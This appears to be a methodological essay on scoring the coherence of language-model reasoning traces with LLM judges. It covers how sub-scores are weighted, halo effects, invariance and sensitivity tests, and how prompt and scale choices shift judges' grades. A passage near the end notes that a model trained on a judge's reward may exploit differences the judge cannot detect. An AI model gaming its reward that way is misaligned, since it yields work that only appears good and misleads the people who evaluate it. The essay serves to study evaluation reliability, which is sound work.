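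A researcher could equalise the influence of the three sub-scores by weighting each in inverse proportion to its spread. In the example, flow would get 67% of the weight, freedom from contradiction 27% and completeness 7%. This is risky when a sub-score hardly varies, because much of its variation may be error in the judge's grading, and the new weights would magnify that error. A sub-score that hardly varies can also still be important. If 99 traces in 100 are free of contradictions, the contradiction sub-score rarely affects the ranking, but a reader would still want to know about the trace that contradicts itself.

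### Indices in use

Pavlova and colleagues used a four-part rubric, included in their paper's appendix, in a related test on a smaller model, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B. GPT-5 graded answers to 50 grade-school mathematics problems from 1 to 10 on each of four criteria: coherence and logical flow, completeness, clarity, and absence of repetition or errors. The reply form ends with a total out of 40, which weights the criteria equally, and the paper doesn't explain why. Contradictions fall under the last criterion, together with factual mistakes and heavy repetition. A trace graded 1 on that criterion and 10 on the others would still get 31 out of 40.

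The prompt also calls for an overall score from 1 to 10, with its own grade descriptions, but the form includes only the total out of 40. The results table lists average coherence for each setting, from 1.1 to 8.9, but doesn't specify whether this is the coherence sub-score or the overall score. This ambiguity matters because the researchers used these averages to choose a setting for their later experiments. They accepted one with an average of 7.5, compared with 8.9 for the unmodified model, as a reasonable balance between coherence and saved computation.

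Inoshita, Omura and colleagues (2026), in *Argument Rarity-based Originality Assessment for AI-Assisted Writing*, use equal weights in a score for student essays. GPT-4.1-mini grades each essay 0, 0.5 or 1 for coherence, which here means freedom from contradiction, and again for logical validity, which covers whether the reasons support the claims. The quality score is

Q = 0.5 · coherence + 0.5 · logical validity.

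The weights have no stated justification. An essay with serious contradictions but valid support gets 0.5, the same score as an essay with partial problems in both consistency and support.

The index then multiplies Q by an originality score. This is meant to make quality a prerequisite, so that an original but illogical essay can't do well. But the originality score is an average of z-scores, which count standard deviations above or below the mean of all the essays. It is therefore negative for a below-average essay, and a lower Q raises that essay's final score. The paper's example of an unoriginal essay has a Q of 1 and a final score of −1.23. If its logic had been bad enough for a Q of 0, its final score would have been 0, close to the average for all essays. Converting originality to a scale that starts at 0 before multiplying would avoid this.

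For code reasoning, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025), in *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, take the plain mean of three ratios:

- *efficiency*: the share of steps that are essential;
- *consistency*: the share of steps after the opening one that follow from earlier steps, which is closer to logical flow than to freedom from contradiction;
- *completeness*: the share of the task's stated requirements that the trace addresses.

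They propose the mean as a combined measure of the three sub-scores and report each score alongside it. LLM judge errors don't affect the scores because people did the grading. Twenty-one graduate students assessed 600 traces from six models, including DeepSeek-R1 and o3-mini, with three students on each task.

Five of the six models averaged near the maximum on consistency (0.93 to 0.98), and only 7.5% of the traces had logic problems, so this third of the index barely distinguished those five models. The same models averaged 0.90 to 0.99 on completeness, even though 44.5% of the traces had completeness problems. This is probably because the most common problem was failure to handle edge cases, such as an empty input or a missing file. The students listed these separately, while the ratio counts stated requirements, so the most common problem may barely affect the index.

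The spreads also gave the components unequal influence. Among DeepSeek-R1's traces, the standard deviation was 0.131 for efficiency and 0.041 for completeness, so redundant steps probably affected a trace's rank more than missing requirements did. (The mean itself had a standard deviation of 0.084, where independent components would have given 0.056, so the three rose and fell together to some extent.)

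Conciseness has a similar effect in *Stop When Reasoning Converges* (Min, Vaccarino and colleagues, 2026), which proposes PUMA, a method that stops a model's reasoning once its steps begin to repeat. The researchers wanted to show that the shortened trace was still a good explanation, so they had GPT-5.4-thinking grade traces from 10 to 100 on four criteria.

| Criterion | Full trace | PUMA | Dynasor |
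|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 67.6 | 64.8 | 57.2 |
| Coherence | 41.5 | 57.5 | 46.9 |
| Conciseness | 15.7 | 40.2 | 25.0 |
| Justification | 51.8 | 54.8 | 46.5 |
| Arithmetic mean | 44.1 | 54.3 | 43.9 |
| Geometric mean of the averages above | 38.9 | 53.5 | 42.0 |

PUMA scores 10.2 points higher than the full traces on the arithmetic mean, and about 60% of that lead comes from conciseness. Without conciseness, the lead would be 5.4 points. PUMA's traces are also slightly less complete than the full ones. The full traces narrowly beat Dynasor, another early-stopping method, on the arithmetic mean but lose to it on the geometric mean, which penalizes their low conciseness grade more heavily.

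Chen, Parker and colleagues (2026), in *Thomson*, have a better basis for their weights. They scored research reports from a model they developed for legal, tax and journalistic work, giving about 40% of the weight to completeness, 35% to factuality (whether the cited sources support the claims), 20% to relevance and 5% to coherence. They showed experts 72 reports from four models, asked which criterion mattered most to the experts' overall impression of each report, and weighted the criteria by how often the experts chose them.

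The experts often chose the criterion with the most damaging flaws, so the weights emphasise what they most wanted improved, as Chen and colleagues acknowledge. A coherence weight of 5% may mean only that few of those 72 reports contradicted themselves. If a later model wrote complete, well-sourced reports that contradicted themselves, the contradictions would barely lower their scores under the old weights.

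Coherence affects the overall score even less than its 5% weight suggests. On legal research, the seven large models' average completeness scores ranged from 0.69 to 0.89, enough to move the overall score by 0.08. Their average coherence scores ranged from 0.98 to 1.00, enough to move it by 0.001. Completeness therefore had about 80 times the effect of coherence, although its weight is only 8 times as large.

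These near-perfect averages may partly result from how the coherence score is calculated. A program extracts the report's claims and pairs up those with similar meanings, and GPT-4.1 checks each pair for inconsistency. The score depends on the share of inconsistent pairs, each of which counts five times as much as a consistent one. If GPT-4.1 checks 500 pairs and finds one inconsistent, such as two different filing deadlines, the report still scores about 0.99.

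*RQEval*, a software package for comparing models, scores "local logical coherence", correctness, agreement between repeated answers, robustness to rewording, efficiency and similarity between repeated traces. Users choose among seven sets of weights for these components. The weight on local logical coherence is 5% in the set for small devices and 35% in the set for legal and compliance work. According to the project's page, the weights are illustrative and users should calibrate them.

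A weighted sum lets high sub-scores make up for low ones. A small entailment model scores coherence by checking consecutive steps for contradictions, so a one-sentence answer automatically gets a perfect score. A model that always returned the same wrong sentence would get full marks for coherence and for the consistency of its answers and traces across runs, and zero for the rest. With the legal weights, its total would be 0.35 + 0.25 + 0.02 = 0.62.

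*DeepResearch RewardBench* (2026) describes a scheme called RACE, in which the judge model generates weights for each task and averages them over several trials. Averaging makes the weights more stable but doesn't justify them. Because the weights differ between tasks, a higher total on one task than on another doesn't necessarily mean a better report.

### Symptoms or ingredients

How to combine the sub-scores, and what evidence would justify the result, depends on whether the index is what measurement theory calls *reflective* or *formative*. In a reflective index, the sub-scores are all effects of one underlying property, as scores on several vocabulary tests may all reflect the size of a person's vocabulary. In a formative index, the sub-scores together define what the index measures. For example, the Human Development Index combines life expectancy, education and income, and using it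 doesn't require assuming that a hidden quantity called development causes all three.

The symptom reading corresponds to a model such as

F = a_F q + e_F,  N = a_N q + e_N,  C = a_C q + e_C,

where q is the trace's underlying coherence, each a is the strength of its effect on a sub-score, and each e is error. If this is right, the three sub-scores should correlate, and q should explain most of the correlation. Dropping one should make the index less precise without changing its meaning. Averaging is useful because errors partly cancel: with three equally noisy, independent sub-scores, the error variance of the mean is a third of that of one.

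That benefit shrinks when one judge gives all three grades in one reply, because its errors are unlikely to be independent. A correlation between the grades doesn't establish the underlying property, because the halo effect would also make the grades correlate. A researcher would need to show that the correlation persists when separate judges grade the components without seeing each other's grades.

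If the index defines coherence as a combination of distinct qualities, the sub-scores need not correlate. Inoshita and colleagues find correlations of only 0.08 to 0.13 between their measure of unusual argument structure and the other parts of their originality score, and they take this as support for including the measure. They are right if originality is also a combination of distinct qualities, but if the parts were meant to reflect a single underlying trait, such low correlations would be a reason not to average them.

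An ingredient index must still meet the earlier conditions for any composite. Its sub-scores must measure what they are named for, its weights must be justified, and its total must track informed human judgement. It must also include every ingredient, because leaving one out changes what the index means. The main conclusions drawn from it should hold under reasonable changes to the weights and the combining rule.

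The two readings lead to opposite treatments of the contradictory trace. If the sub-scores are symptoms, a 0.20 between two scores of 0.95 looks like a grading error, and averaging is a sensible way to reduce its effect. If they are ingredients, the 0.20 may accurately reflect a serious defect, and averaging hides it. A gate or a minimum makes sense only on the ingredient reading.

For a single trace, the ingredient reading seems better. Version B is missing a line and version D has an extra one, and fixing one defect doesn't fix the other. The symptom reading is more plausible for comparisons between models, because a weak model may well write traces that are disconnected, contradictory and incomplete at once. Evidence that the sub-scores reflect one underlying property across models would not justify using an average that hides a contradiction in a single trace.

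Much of the OECD's *Handbook on Constructing Composite Indicators*, produced with the Joint Research Centre, also applies to combining coherence scores, although its technical guidelines were written for indices that rank countries on matters such as competitiveness and innovation. In a guide to the same methods, Maggino (2009) places checking how many dimensions underlie the indicators before choosing weights, and warns that the procedure is far from objective even though it has a scientific definition. Kovacic advises that no weighting scheme fits every case, and that an index needs a theoretical framework and transparency. Among the indices above, the one from Chen and colleagues comes closest to following this advice, because readers can find out where its weights came from and disagree with them.

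### One number or a profile

Some tasks require a single number. A program that picks the best of 16 candidate traces has to rank them, and a training algorithm usually needs one reward. An explicit formula also lets readers inspect how the scores are weighted. Readers who choose between two models using three separate scores will also weigh them somehow, but nobody can inspect those weights. The OECD, in notes on its own composite indices, repeats the standard argument that one index is easier to interpret than a trend across many indicators. It adds that users often misinterpret such indices when their construction is unclear.

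Tracking the index over time makes a general decline easy to notice, but opposite changes in the sub-scores can cancel out. If training raised average completeness by 0.06 and lowered freedom from contradiction by 0.06, the mean would stay level. A developer who monitors the index should also set an alarm for each sub-score.

A profile reports the sub-scores side by side, which shows what needs repair. Often it is also enough to rank two traces without weights. If one trace is at least as good as another on every sub-score and better on at least one, it ranks higher under every weighted sum with positive weights. The order depends on the choice of weights only when the sub-scores conflict, and a researcher can then report where it changes. For the contradictory and mediocre traces, it changes at a weight of 36% on freedom from contradiction.

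An evaluation can report both the sub-scores and their sum, with a rule for when the sub-scores disagree. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026), which presents an AI research assistant, scores each result out of 75 for scientific quality and out of 25 for the execution of the research. Its rubric treats these two scores as the main outcomes and their sum as secondary. When the two scores disagree materially, the rubric forbids calling a platform generally superior based on the sum alone.

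## Whether the sub-scores are distinct and respond to the right changes

Separate scores for flow, contradiction and completeness help a reader only if they can differ from one another and each responds to its own kind of defect. Listing the three criteria separately in a rubric doesn't guarantee either condition.

### Three sub-scores that behave like one

For *Filtered Reasoning Score*, the researchers sampled 16 traces per problem from nine open-weight models, none larger than 14 billion parameters, on six benchmarks. GPT-4o-mini, a 2024 model, graded 13,500 of the traces from 1 to 5 on four criteria:

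- *faithfulness*, the paper's name for internal consistency without leaps or contradictions;
- *coherence*, smooth and logical progression from step to step;
- *utility*, whether each step is correct and helps to solve the problem;
- *factuality*, whether each statement is accurate and grounded in the problem.

The judge received the question, the trace and the correct answer, and returned all four grades in one reply. The researchers rescaled each grade to between 0 and 1 and averaged the four with equal weight. The final score covers only the 10% of traces in which a model was most confident, because a system that picks its answers by confidence would show users those traces. Confidence is the mean probability of the least likely tenth of a trace's tokens.

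The coherence score can distinguish models with nearly the same accuracy. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B answered 68.2% of the questions correctly and Phi-4-Reasoning answered 68.9%, but their coherence scores were 88.5 and 69.7 out of 100.

The sub-scores are much harder to separate. Across the 54 combinations of model and benchmark, faithfulness, coherence and utility had Spearman correlations of 0.90 to 0.98 with one another. Factuality correlated with each of them at only 0.35 to 0.61. Ranking the models by coherence alone gives almost the same order as ranking them by all four sub-scores (correlation of at least 0.99). Three quarters of the stated weight therefore goes to three sub-scores that rise and fall almost together.

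The rubric's wording explains some of this. A judge following it should deduct marks for "logical leaps without justification" under faithfulness and for "missing connecting logic" under coherence, so version B of the clinic trace, which lacks the multiplication, would lose marks on both. The wording doesn't explain the scores for a trace in which Phi-4-Reasoning reached the right answer to a grade-school problem about howling wolves and then kept repeating itself. GPT-4o-mini gave that trace 5 for factuality and 2 for everything else, although the rubric lists repetition as a fault only under utility.

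The correlations are also between averages, which can correlate much more strongly than grades on single traces. Suppose each grade is the sum of the model's general level, which the two sub-scores share, and independent noise with twice the standard deviation. The two sub-scores would then correlate at 1/(1 + 4) = 0.2 on single traces, but their averages over 50 traces would correlate at 1/(1 + 4/50), or about 0.93. The published figures are therefore compatible with sub-scores that often differ on the same trace.

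The range of models matters too. Gemma-7B scored 26.3 and the next-weakest model 63.1, and a group that includes one very poor performer tends to produce higher correlations. Zhu (2026), in *Three Ways Classical Test Theory Can Mislead About LLM Judges*, demonstrates the general problem with KR-20, a statistic that measures how consistently the items of a checklist rank a set of answers. For K items with an average correlation of r̄, it is roughly

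K · r̄ / (1 + (K − 1) · r̄).

Claude Haiku 4.5 checked short science answers against ten-item checklists. KR-20, a measure of internal consistency, was 0.522 for its verdicts and 0.523 for error-free verdicts. In simulations, Zhu held the judge's error rate at 4.7% and moved KR-20 from 0.01 to 0.68 by varying only how much the answers differed in quality. High consistency among sub-scores may therefore reflect the choice of traces more than the judge.

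Including the correct answer in the prompt could also have made the grades more alike. *Grading Needs a Rubric, Not Intelligence* (2026), a study of exam marking, found that the official answer accounts for nearly all of a rubric's effect. But GPT-4o-mini's grades didn't depend only on whether the answer was correct. The trace about the wolves had the correct answer, and so did another that got a 2 on all four criteria. That second trace first gave the greatest common factor of 6432 and 132 as 4, then corrected this to 12 and rechecked it several times.

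Ten people each graded 50 of the traces, 500 in all, with the correct answer in view but not the judge's grades. Over the resulting 2,000 pairs of grades, their grades had a correlation of 0.73 with GPT-4o-mini's, and 78% of the pairs were within one point. (Two raters choosing at random from five grades would come within one point 52% of the time.) This is good evidence that the judge can tell better traces from worse ones, but weak evidence that it can tell the criteria apart, because the correlation pools all four. A judge that gave each trace one overall grade and repeated it for every criterion could do well on this test, especially if the people did something similar.

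Failure categories can overlap as much as grades do. In *Agreeing on the Answer but Not the Reason*, Beesetty (2026) used Claude Sonnet 5 to look for several kinds of failure in mathematical reasoning by twelve models. One was "compositional collapse", in which a model notices a necessary part of the problem and then drops or misapplies it. Half of the failures (50.1%) showed evidence of more than one kind. The program gave each failure a single label by testing for the kinds in a fixed order, and the share labelled as collapse ranged from 26.4% to 76.4% depending only on which order was used.

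### Real association, halo, or a single reply

Sub-scores may rise and fall together for three main reasons. The qualities may really occur together, the judge may show a halo effect (one overall impression influencing every grade), or the format may link the grades. When a language model returns several grades in one reply, it predicts each grade from text that includes the grades it has already written.

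A researcher can tell these apart by changing how the judge works and seeing what happens to the grades.

| Change | Qualities occur together | Halo effect | Grades linked by the single reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Same judge, one call per criterion | correlation stays | correlation stays, at least in part | correlation falls |
| A different judge for each criterion | correlation stays | correlation falls | correlation falls |
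| One property damaged, all criteria graded in one reply | one sub-score moves | several move | several move |

In the second test, a correlation that remains could come from a preference the different judges share, such as one for fluent prose. The last test is the most informative because the researcher knows which property changed.

The GPT-4o-mini results don't settle whether grades given in the same reply influence each other. Factuality came last in each reply and differed most from the others, so the earlier grades did not fully determine it. But the researchers did not repeat the grading with a separate call for each criterion. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* (2026) uses one call per criterion for its main results, citing halo effects in human rating that psychologists have documented since 1920, and runs the whole rubric in a single call only for comparison.

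### An audit of essay graders

The most careful measurement of halo in LLM judges is *LLM Judges as Raters*. Sunkavalli (2026) fixed the hypotheses and analysis before collecting data. Twelve judges, including several Claude models up to Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6, graded 977 essays that students wrote in Portuguese as practice for Brazil's national school-leaving exam. The exam has five criteria, each worth 200 points.

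Good writers tend to be good at several things, so Sunkavalli did not count the raw correlation between criteria as halo. The audit instead fits a statistical model that predicts each grade from the essay's quality, the judge's severity and the criterion's difficulty. The residual is the actual grade minus the prediction. If a judge who grades an essay higher than predicted on grammar also tends to grade it higher than predicted on argument, the residuals for those two criteria correlate. Halo is the average of these correlations over all pairs of criteria. The raw correlations ranged from 0.48 to 0.79. The residual correlations ranged from 0.15 to 0.49 and averaged 0.26, so most of the raw association was not evidence of halo.

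When Sunkavalli had the judges grade the same English essays on the same criteria as trained human raters, the judges showed less halo than the raters. The planned comparison had suggested the opposite, with the human raters' halo averaging 0.15, but it used human ratings of English essays that the judges had not graded, on different criteria.

| English essay set | Judges: range | Judges: median | The two human raters |
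|---|---|---|---|
| Set 7 | 0.07–0.36 | 0.19 | 0.36 and 0.47 |
| Set 8 | 0.27–0.58 | 0.37 | 0.53 and 0.59 |

No judge showed more halo than the more halo-prone human on either set. Sunkavalli still regards the question as open, with good reason, because the extra check was done after the planned result was known and the measure is unstable. The same human raters score between 0.00 and 0.26 when the model includes only human grades, and between 0.36 and 0.59 when it also includes the judges' grades.

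When six of the cheaper judges graded each criterion in a separate call, median halo fell from 0.31 to 0.16, and five of the six improved. About half of the halo in these judges therefore came from grading all the criteria in one reply. The rest could come from an impression that the judge forms again in each call, or from a real association that the statistical model missed.

For coherence scores, the finding about people may matter more than the one about judges, because researchers usually validate sub-scores against human sub-scores. If human graders also let one impression affect every criterion, a judge can match them closely without measuring flow, contradiction and completeness separately.

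### Edits that should move a score and edits that should not

Damaging one property at a time avoids this difficulty. C2-Faith did this for completeness by deleting steps. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *A Judge Should Know What Changed*, argue that such tests need to be paired with edits that should not change the judge's verdict. Let J(x) be the judge's verdict on a text x, and T(x) the text after an edit.

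- *Invariance*: S = Pr[J(T(x)) = J(x)], over edits that leave the relevant property unchanged.
- *Sensitivity*: R = Pr[J(T(x)) ≠ J(x)], over edits that change it.

A good judge scores near 1 on both S and R, and neither score is very informative alone. A judge that gives every trace a 4 has an S of 1 and an R of 0, while one that changes its grade after any edit has an S of 0 and an R of 1. Both judges average 0.5, so Chen and colleagues report S and R separately instead of combining them.

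The same edit can test invariance for one sub-score and sensitivity for another. The table shows how each sub-score should respond to edits of the sound clinic trace. It assumes that the judge sees only the trace, that flow means stating prerequisites before using them, and that completeness means writing out every step and the answer.

| Edit to version A | Flow | Freedom from contradiction | Completeness |
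|---|---|---|---|
| Reword the lines, keep the content | same | same | same |
| Move the multiplication below the subtraction | falls | same | same |
| Delete the multiplication (version B) | falls | same | falls |
| Delete the last line | same | same | falls |
| Change 42 to 46 and carry it through (version C) | same | same | same |
| Add "The clinic can see all the booked patients" (version D) | same | falls | same |
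| Start from four nurses and carry it through (version E) | same | same | same |

Moving the multiplication and deleting the last line can show whether flow and completeness are distinct, because each edit should lower only one of the two scores. Version B should lower both, so it can't show this on its own.

A halo effect appears in this test as low invariance. Suppose a judge correctly lowers the contradiction sub-score for version D but also lowers it for B and C because those traces seem worse overall. Its sensitivity is 1, because it lowered the sub-score for the only edit that should change it. Its invariance is 4/6, or 0.67, because it also lowered the sub-score for two of the six edits that should leave it unchanged.

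R counts any change in a grade, even when a judge raises the flow grade after the multiplication is removed, so a researcher should also check the direction of the change. Some judges give different grades to identical text, so the researcher also needs to regrade the unedited trace to measure how much of the change is noise.

#### Steady judges that miss most changes

Chen and colleagues measured both quantities for a different property, overclaiming, where a scientific claim goes further than its evidence. Some edits widened a claim's scope, for instance from one river basin to all basins. Others made the claim more certain, for instance by removing "may". One language model wrote the edits and another checked them. Three people who didn't know which version was the original then judged whether each edited claim went further. Of 288 edits meant to change the property, 246 passed.

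The seven judges were smaller, cheaper models: Claude Haiku 4.5, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, DeepSeek V4 Flash, GLM-4.7 Flash, Llama 4 Scout, Mistral Small 3.2 and Nemotron 3 Nano. The researchers asked each for a graded score and set their own cut-off for what counted as a changed verdict, keeping S at 0.90 or above for every judge. S averaged 0.945 and R averaged 0.319. This means the judges' verdicts changed after about one in 18 irrelevant edits and fewer than one in three of the edits that mattered.

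| Edit | Should the verdict change? | How often it did |
|---|---|---|
| Stronger quantifier, such as "all" for "some" | yes | 44.5% |
| Claim extended to a neighbouring field | yes | 44.5% |
| Conditions removed | yes | 37.9% |
| Intensifier added | yes | 23.5% |
| Hedge removed | yes | 21.0% |
| Clauses reordered | no | 8.4% |
| Level of formality changed | no | 5.3% |
| Formatting changed | no | 2.9% |

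Claude Haiku 4.5 was the most sensitive judge, with an R of 0.561. Llama 4 Scout was the least sensitive (0.093) but tied for the highest invariance (0.979), which measures how steady scores stay under irrelevant edits. A test of invariance alone would therefore have ranked Llama 4 Scout joint first despite its low sensitivity.

These numbers do not carry over to coherence. Removing "may" is a subtle edit, and a judge might notice a missing multiplication or an added contradiction more easily. The seven judges are also weaker than the best models of late 2026. But in coherence scoring too, consistent grades are no evidence that a judge responds to the property it is grading.

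Chen and colleagues had to discard two kinds of irrelevant edits, padding and elaboration, because the annotators couldn't agree on whether these edits left the claim unchanged. Some of the padding phrases, such as "as is well known", assert something new. Tests of coherence would have the same problem, since people already disagree about how much a writer must spell out.

#### Labels that surface form can predict

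A judge's low sensitivity can go unnoticed when the labels used to test it are predictable from form. Chen and colleagues trained simple programs on features such as length, punctuation, formatting and short strings of characters, with no means of following the content. They tested the programs on public benchmarks that pair a preferred response with a rejected one, where guessing would get half of the pairs right. The programs got 54.7% right on RM-Bench, 62.4% on both RewardBench and RewardBench 2, and 67.4% on MT-Bench, where the labels are human votes.

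This can happen despite precautions. RewardBench limited the length of its preferred responses to stop judges from scoring well by favouring long answers. The preferred response is now the shorter one in 59.7% of pairs, so a judge that always favours short answers beats chance.

A program that ignores meaning can match a judge that agrees with 65% of MT-Bench votes, so agreement at that level is not evidence that the judge responds to meaning. Agreement of 85% would be stronger evidence. The figure to report is the gap between the judge and the best such program. Coherence scores need the same comparison, because if every damaged trace in a test set is shorter than its original, a judge can identify the damaged traces by counting lines.

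### Changes to the prompt, the scale and the judge

A score should also stay the same when the researcher changes something that has no bearing on the trace. Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, tested this by rewording the instruction. They gave 25 judges the same items under two wordings that asked for the same decision, and also repeated each wording unchanged. The cost of rewording is

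ΔJSS = (agreement between the two wordings) − (agreement between repeats of one wording).

Subtracting the second term separates the effect of the wording from the judge's own randomness. When Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the coherence of news summaries from 1 to 5, agreement was 99.8% between repeats and 79.2% between wordings, a difference of about 21 points.

| Task | Average ΔJSS |
|---|---|
| Coherence of a summary, 1–5 | −0.181 |
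| Whether a statement is true | −0.057 |
| Which response people preferred | −0.045 |
| Which passage is more relevant | −0.034 |

Coherence scores lose the most agreement, mainly because they use a five-point scale, which has more boundaries for a grade to cross than a yes-or-no question. When Bellibatlu and colleagues merged grades 4 and 5 into "high" and the rest into "low", the loss fell to 0.074, so about 59% of the original loss came from the width of the scale. Most grade changes were of a single point. The averages exclude judges that gave the same score on fewer than 90% of repeats, because such inconsistent judges have little agreement left to lose. DeepSeek V4 Pro was excluded on coherence, at 74%.

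Accuracy on the same task was low. Only 6 of the 25 judges matched the experts' rounded average grade on more than 40% of the summaries, and the best, a Claude Sonnet model, matched it on 45.2%. Giving every summary a 4 would have matched 34.8%. One coherence grade from one prompt is therefore a poor basis for a decision about a single text, although exact matching is a harsh standard for a five-point scale and these texts are summaries rather than reasoning traces.

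The prompt's wording made a larger difference in the study of reasoning failures. Beesetty compared Claude Sonnet 5's labels for compositional collapse with those of native speakers of the eleven languages in the test. The model's original prompt defined the category more broadly than the speakers' instructions did, and kappa against one set of speakers was 0.147. Given the speakers' instructions word for word, the model reached 0.636 on the 106 traces where both it and the speakers gave a definite label. Kappa between two sets of speakers was 0.659. A reader who saw only the first result would have concluded that the model couldn't recognise this failure.

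Even the numbers used on the scale can affect how well a judge's grades agree with human grades. Fujinuma had small judge models grade the coherence of summaries on four versions of the same five-point scale. The table gives their Spearman correlations with human grades.

| Labels on the scale | Qwen2.5-14B | Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|
| 0–4 | 0.45 | 0.38 |
| 1–5 | 0.47 | 0.31 |
| 2–6 | 0.31 | 0.26 |
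| 3–7 | 0.34 | 0.43 |

These models favour particular digits. On the 2–6 scale, for example, the Llama judges chose 4 far too often. Smaller models in the same family have similar habits, and Fujinuma uses this to correct the larger one by choosing the grade with the highest value of

log p_main − λ · log p_small,

where p_main and p_small are the probabilities that the two models assign to a grade and λ sets the strength of the correction. For Qwen2.5-14B, this raised the average correlation over the four scales from 0.39 to 0.44.

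Newer judges are more reliable, at least on simpler tasks. Vaugrante and Hagendorff (2026), in *How Much Do LLM-as-a-Judge Design Choices Matter?*, tested ten models, including GPT-5.6 Terra, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.7 Flash. Averaged over all prompts and scales, the judges' ratings of sentiment and toxicity differed from the human average by only 0.11 points on a seven-point scale. The judges were also right 96.5% of the time about whether an answer to a difficult question matched the correct one, and reducing how much they reasoned first made no difference.

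The remaining differences came mostly from the choice of model. Judges with similar accuracy made opposite mistakes, with some passing wrong answers and others failing right ones. The mix also depended on how detailed the prompt was, with passed wrong answers making up 81.3% of the judges' errors under the shortest prompt and 52.4% under the longest. Changing the rating scale affected toxicity scores most, moving the average by as much as 0.93 points, mainly because judges treated the 0 on a scale from −3 to 3 as "neutral" rather than as the middle. Coherence is a matter of judgement, as toxicity is, so I don't expect its scores to be as steady as those for sentiment.

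A judge's severity, its general tendency to grade high or low, is easy to overlook because it doesn't affect correlations. In Sunkavalli's audit, which graded the Portuguese essays out of 1,000, Llama 3.3 70B averaged 30 points above the human reference and Claude Sonnet 4.6 averaged 189 points below it. Their correlations with the human grades were almost the same, at 0.50 and 0.53. On the English essays, the gap between the harshest and most lenient judges was 15% to 33% of the scale, while the two trained human graders differed by about 1%. If different judges score two models, an average coherence of 7 for one and 8 for the other may therefore not show which model reasons better.

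Updates to a judge can have the same effect. Replacing Claude Sonnet 4.5 with Sonnet 4.6 lowered the average grade for the same essays by 133 points. Regrading 100 essays with known human grades under each version, and correcting for the difference, removed almost all of the average shift, but the judges still disagreed about particular essays.

### Choosing and training models on the score

These shifts matter most when a researcher uses the score to make a choice. Pavlova and colleagues, for example, accepted a training setting with an average coherence of 7.5, compared with 8.9 for the unmodified model. The shift between the two Sonnet versions, rescaled to their 1–10 scale, would be about 1.2 points, nearly the whole 1.4-point difference. Such a comparison is safe only if the same version of the same judge grades both models.

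*Filtered Reasoning Score* compares the quality of a model's most confident trace with that of a random one, for each combination of model and benchmark. The filtered score predicted the gain from choosing the most confident trace with a correlation of 0.49, while accuracy and the unfiltered score did not predict it reliably. Some of this relationship follows from the definitions, since the filtered score and the gain both depend on the quality of a model's most confident traces. The correlation was still 0.37 when Claude Haiku 4.5 graded the gain, so it isn't only an artifact of grading by GPT-4o-mini.

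Training tests a score more severely than selection does, because the model can learn to produce whatever earns a high grade. Kim and Yang added their TRACE score, which rewards orderly argumentative form, to rewards for accuracy and length, and gave accuracy the most weight. Training on grade-school mathematics with all three rewards produced accuracies of 84.69% and 59.90% on two tests, compared with 77.86% and 57.93% without TRACE. The score was therefore useful as a supplement, although the higher accuracy doesn't establish that the reasoning became more coherent. A model trained on TRACE alone learned to write almost nothing.

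*Causally-Enhanced Reinforcement Policy Optimization* (2025) also trains on a coherence score, but computes it from the model's internals instead of asking a judge. It measures how strongly the prompt influences the written reasoning and how strongly the reasoning influences the answer. A power mean combines this score, c, with accuracy, a. With a weight w between 0 and 1, its general form is

(w · a^p + (1 − w) · c^p)^(1/p).

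At p = 1 this is a weighted arithmetic mean, and as p decreases, a high score on one part compensates less for a low score on the other. The method is meant to discourage correct answers that come with spurious reasoning.

When the reward does come from a judge, the judge's sensitivity limits what training can teach. Chen and colleagues point out that a model in training may exploit any difference the judge cannot detect. If a judge gives versions A and B of the clinic trace the same grade, the model has no incentive to write out the multiplication, and any additional reward for brevity would favour leaving it out.

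## Coherence compared with correct answers and with the model's actual computation

Coherent and incoherent traces can both end in right or wrong answers. The table gives an example of each combination. In the table, a trace counts as coherent if its steps connect and don't contradict one another, whether or not its facts are true.

| | Right answer | Wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Coherent trace | version A of the clinic trace | the girl in the Green Day video |
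| Incoherent trace | the violin mute | 18 changed to 36 |

In *How Long Reasoning Chains Influence LLMs' Judgment of Answer Factuality*, Tu, Ni and Bi (2026) asked Qwen3-8B who the girl in Green Day's "21 Guns" video was. The model placed the song on the wrong album, supposed that a fan had taken part in the shoot, and settled on Amanda Kessel. The right answer is Lisa Stelly. Each sentence of the model's reasoning leads to the next, so a reader who doesn't know the video has little to object to.

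The violin case comes from a set of physics solutions that Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026) collected for *The Answer Is Not the Argument*. Part of the question was whether a mute on the bridge moves a certain resonance frequency up or down. The model answered "down", which is right because the added mass lowers the frequency. But its reasoning relied on a fall in amplitude, which is a different quantity.

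The last case is artificial because the models in *Many Paths to the Same Mistake* (2026) had to write reasoning leading to a given wrong answer. In one trace the model correctly derived 18, then revised the calculation without justification to reach 36.

### How often right answers have flawed reasoning

Yeadon and colleagues had GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 and Gemini 3.1 Pro each solve 79 hard physics questions. They then located the first false step, if any, in each of the 237 solutions, using annotations from physicists and two language models. One of those two models, GPT-5.5, had also written a third of the solutions. In total, 130 solutions had a right answer and no error, 24 had a right answer and an error, and 83 had a wrong answer and an error.

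No solution combined a wrong answer with error-free steps, and none could by this standard, because the step that states the answer must also be true. A trace with a wrong answer, like the Green Day one, can count as coherent only if the score ignores whether the premises are true.

In 22 of the 24 right answers with an error, the error didn't affect the conclusion. The model had repaired or abandoned it (8), made a false side remark (7), or made a numerical or algebraic slip that left the requested result unchanged (7). Only two of the 154 right answers, including the violin answer, lacked a valid supporting argument.

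Other studies found flawed reasoning behind right answers far more often, partly because they tested weaker models and partly because they counted flaws differently. In *When Small Models Are Right for Wrong Reasons* (2026), three models with 7 to 8 billion parameters gave reasoning that scored below the paper's threshold for 50% to 69% of their right answers. An earlier paper by Mishra, Pathiraja and colleagues, *Investigating the Shortcomings of LLMs in Step-by-Step Legal Reasoning* (2025), found that GPT-4o answered 73.7% of civil procedure questions correctly but answered only 44.5% correctly with error-free premises. About 40% of its right answers therefore had an error in the premises.

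The legal figure may be too high, because GPT-4o was also the judge. In the paper's example, the judge marks a premise as an error for calling a student's plans "somewhat ambiguous", though the authors also describe her plans as ambiguous. Automated checks can also miss errors. *EngTrace* (2025), a benchmark of engineering problems, reports that its two checks together found fewer than half of the flawed steps inside correct answers.

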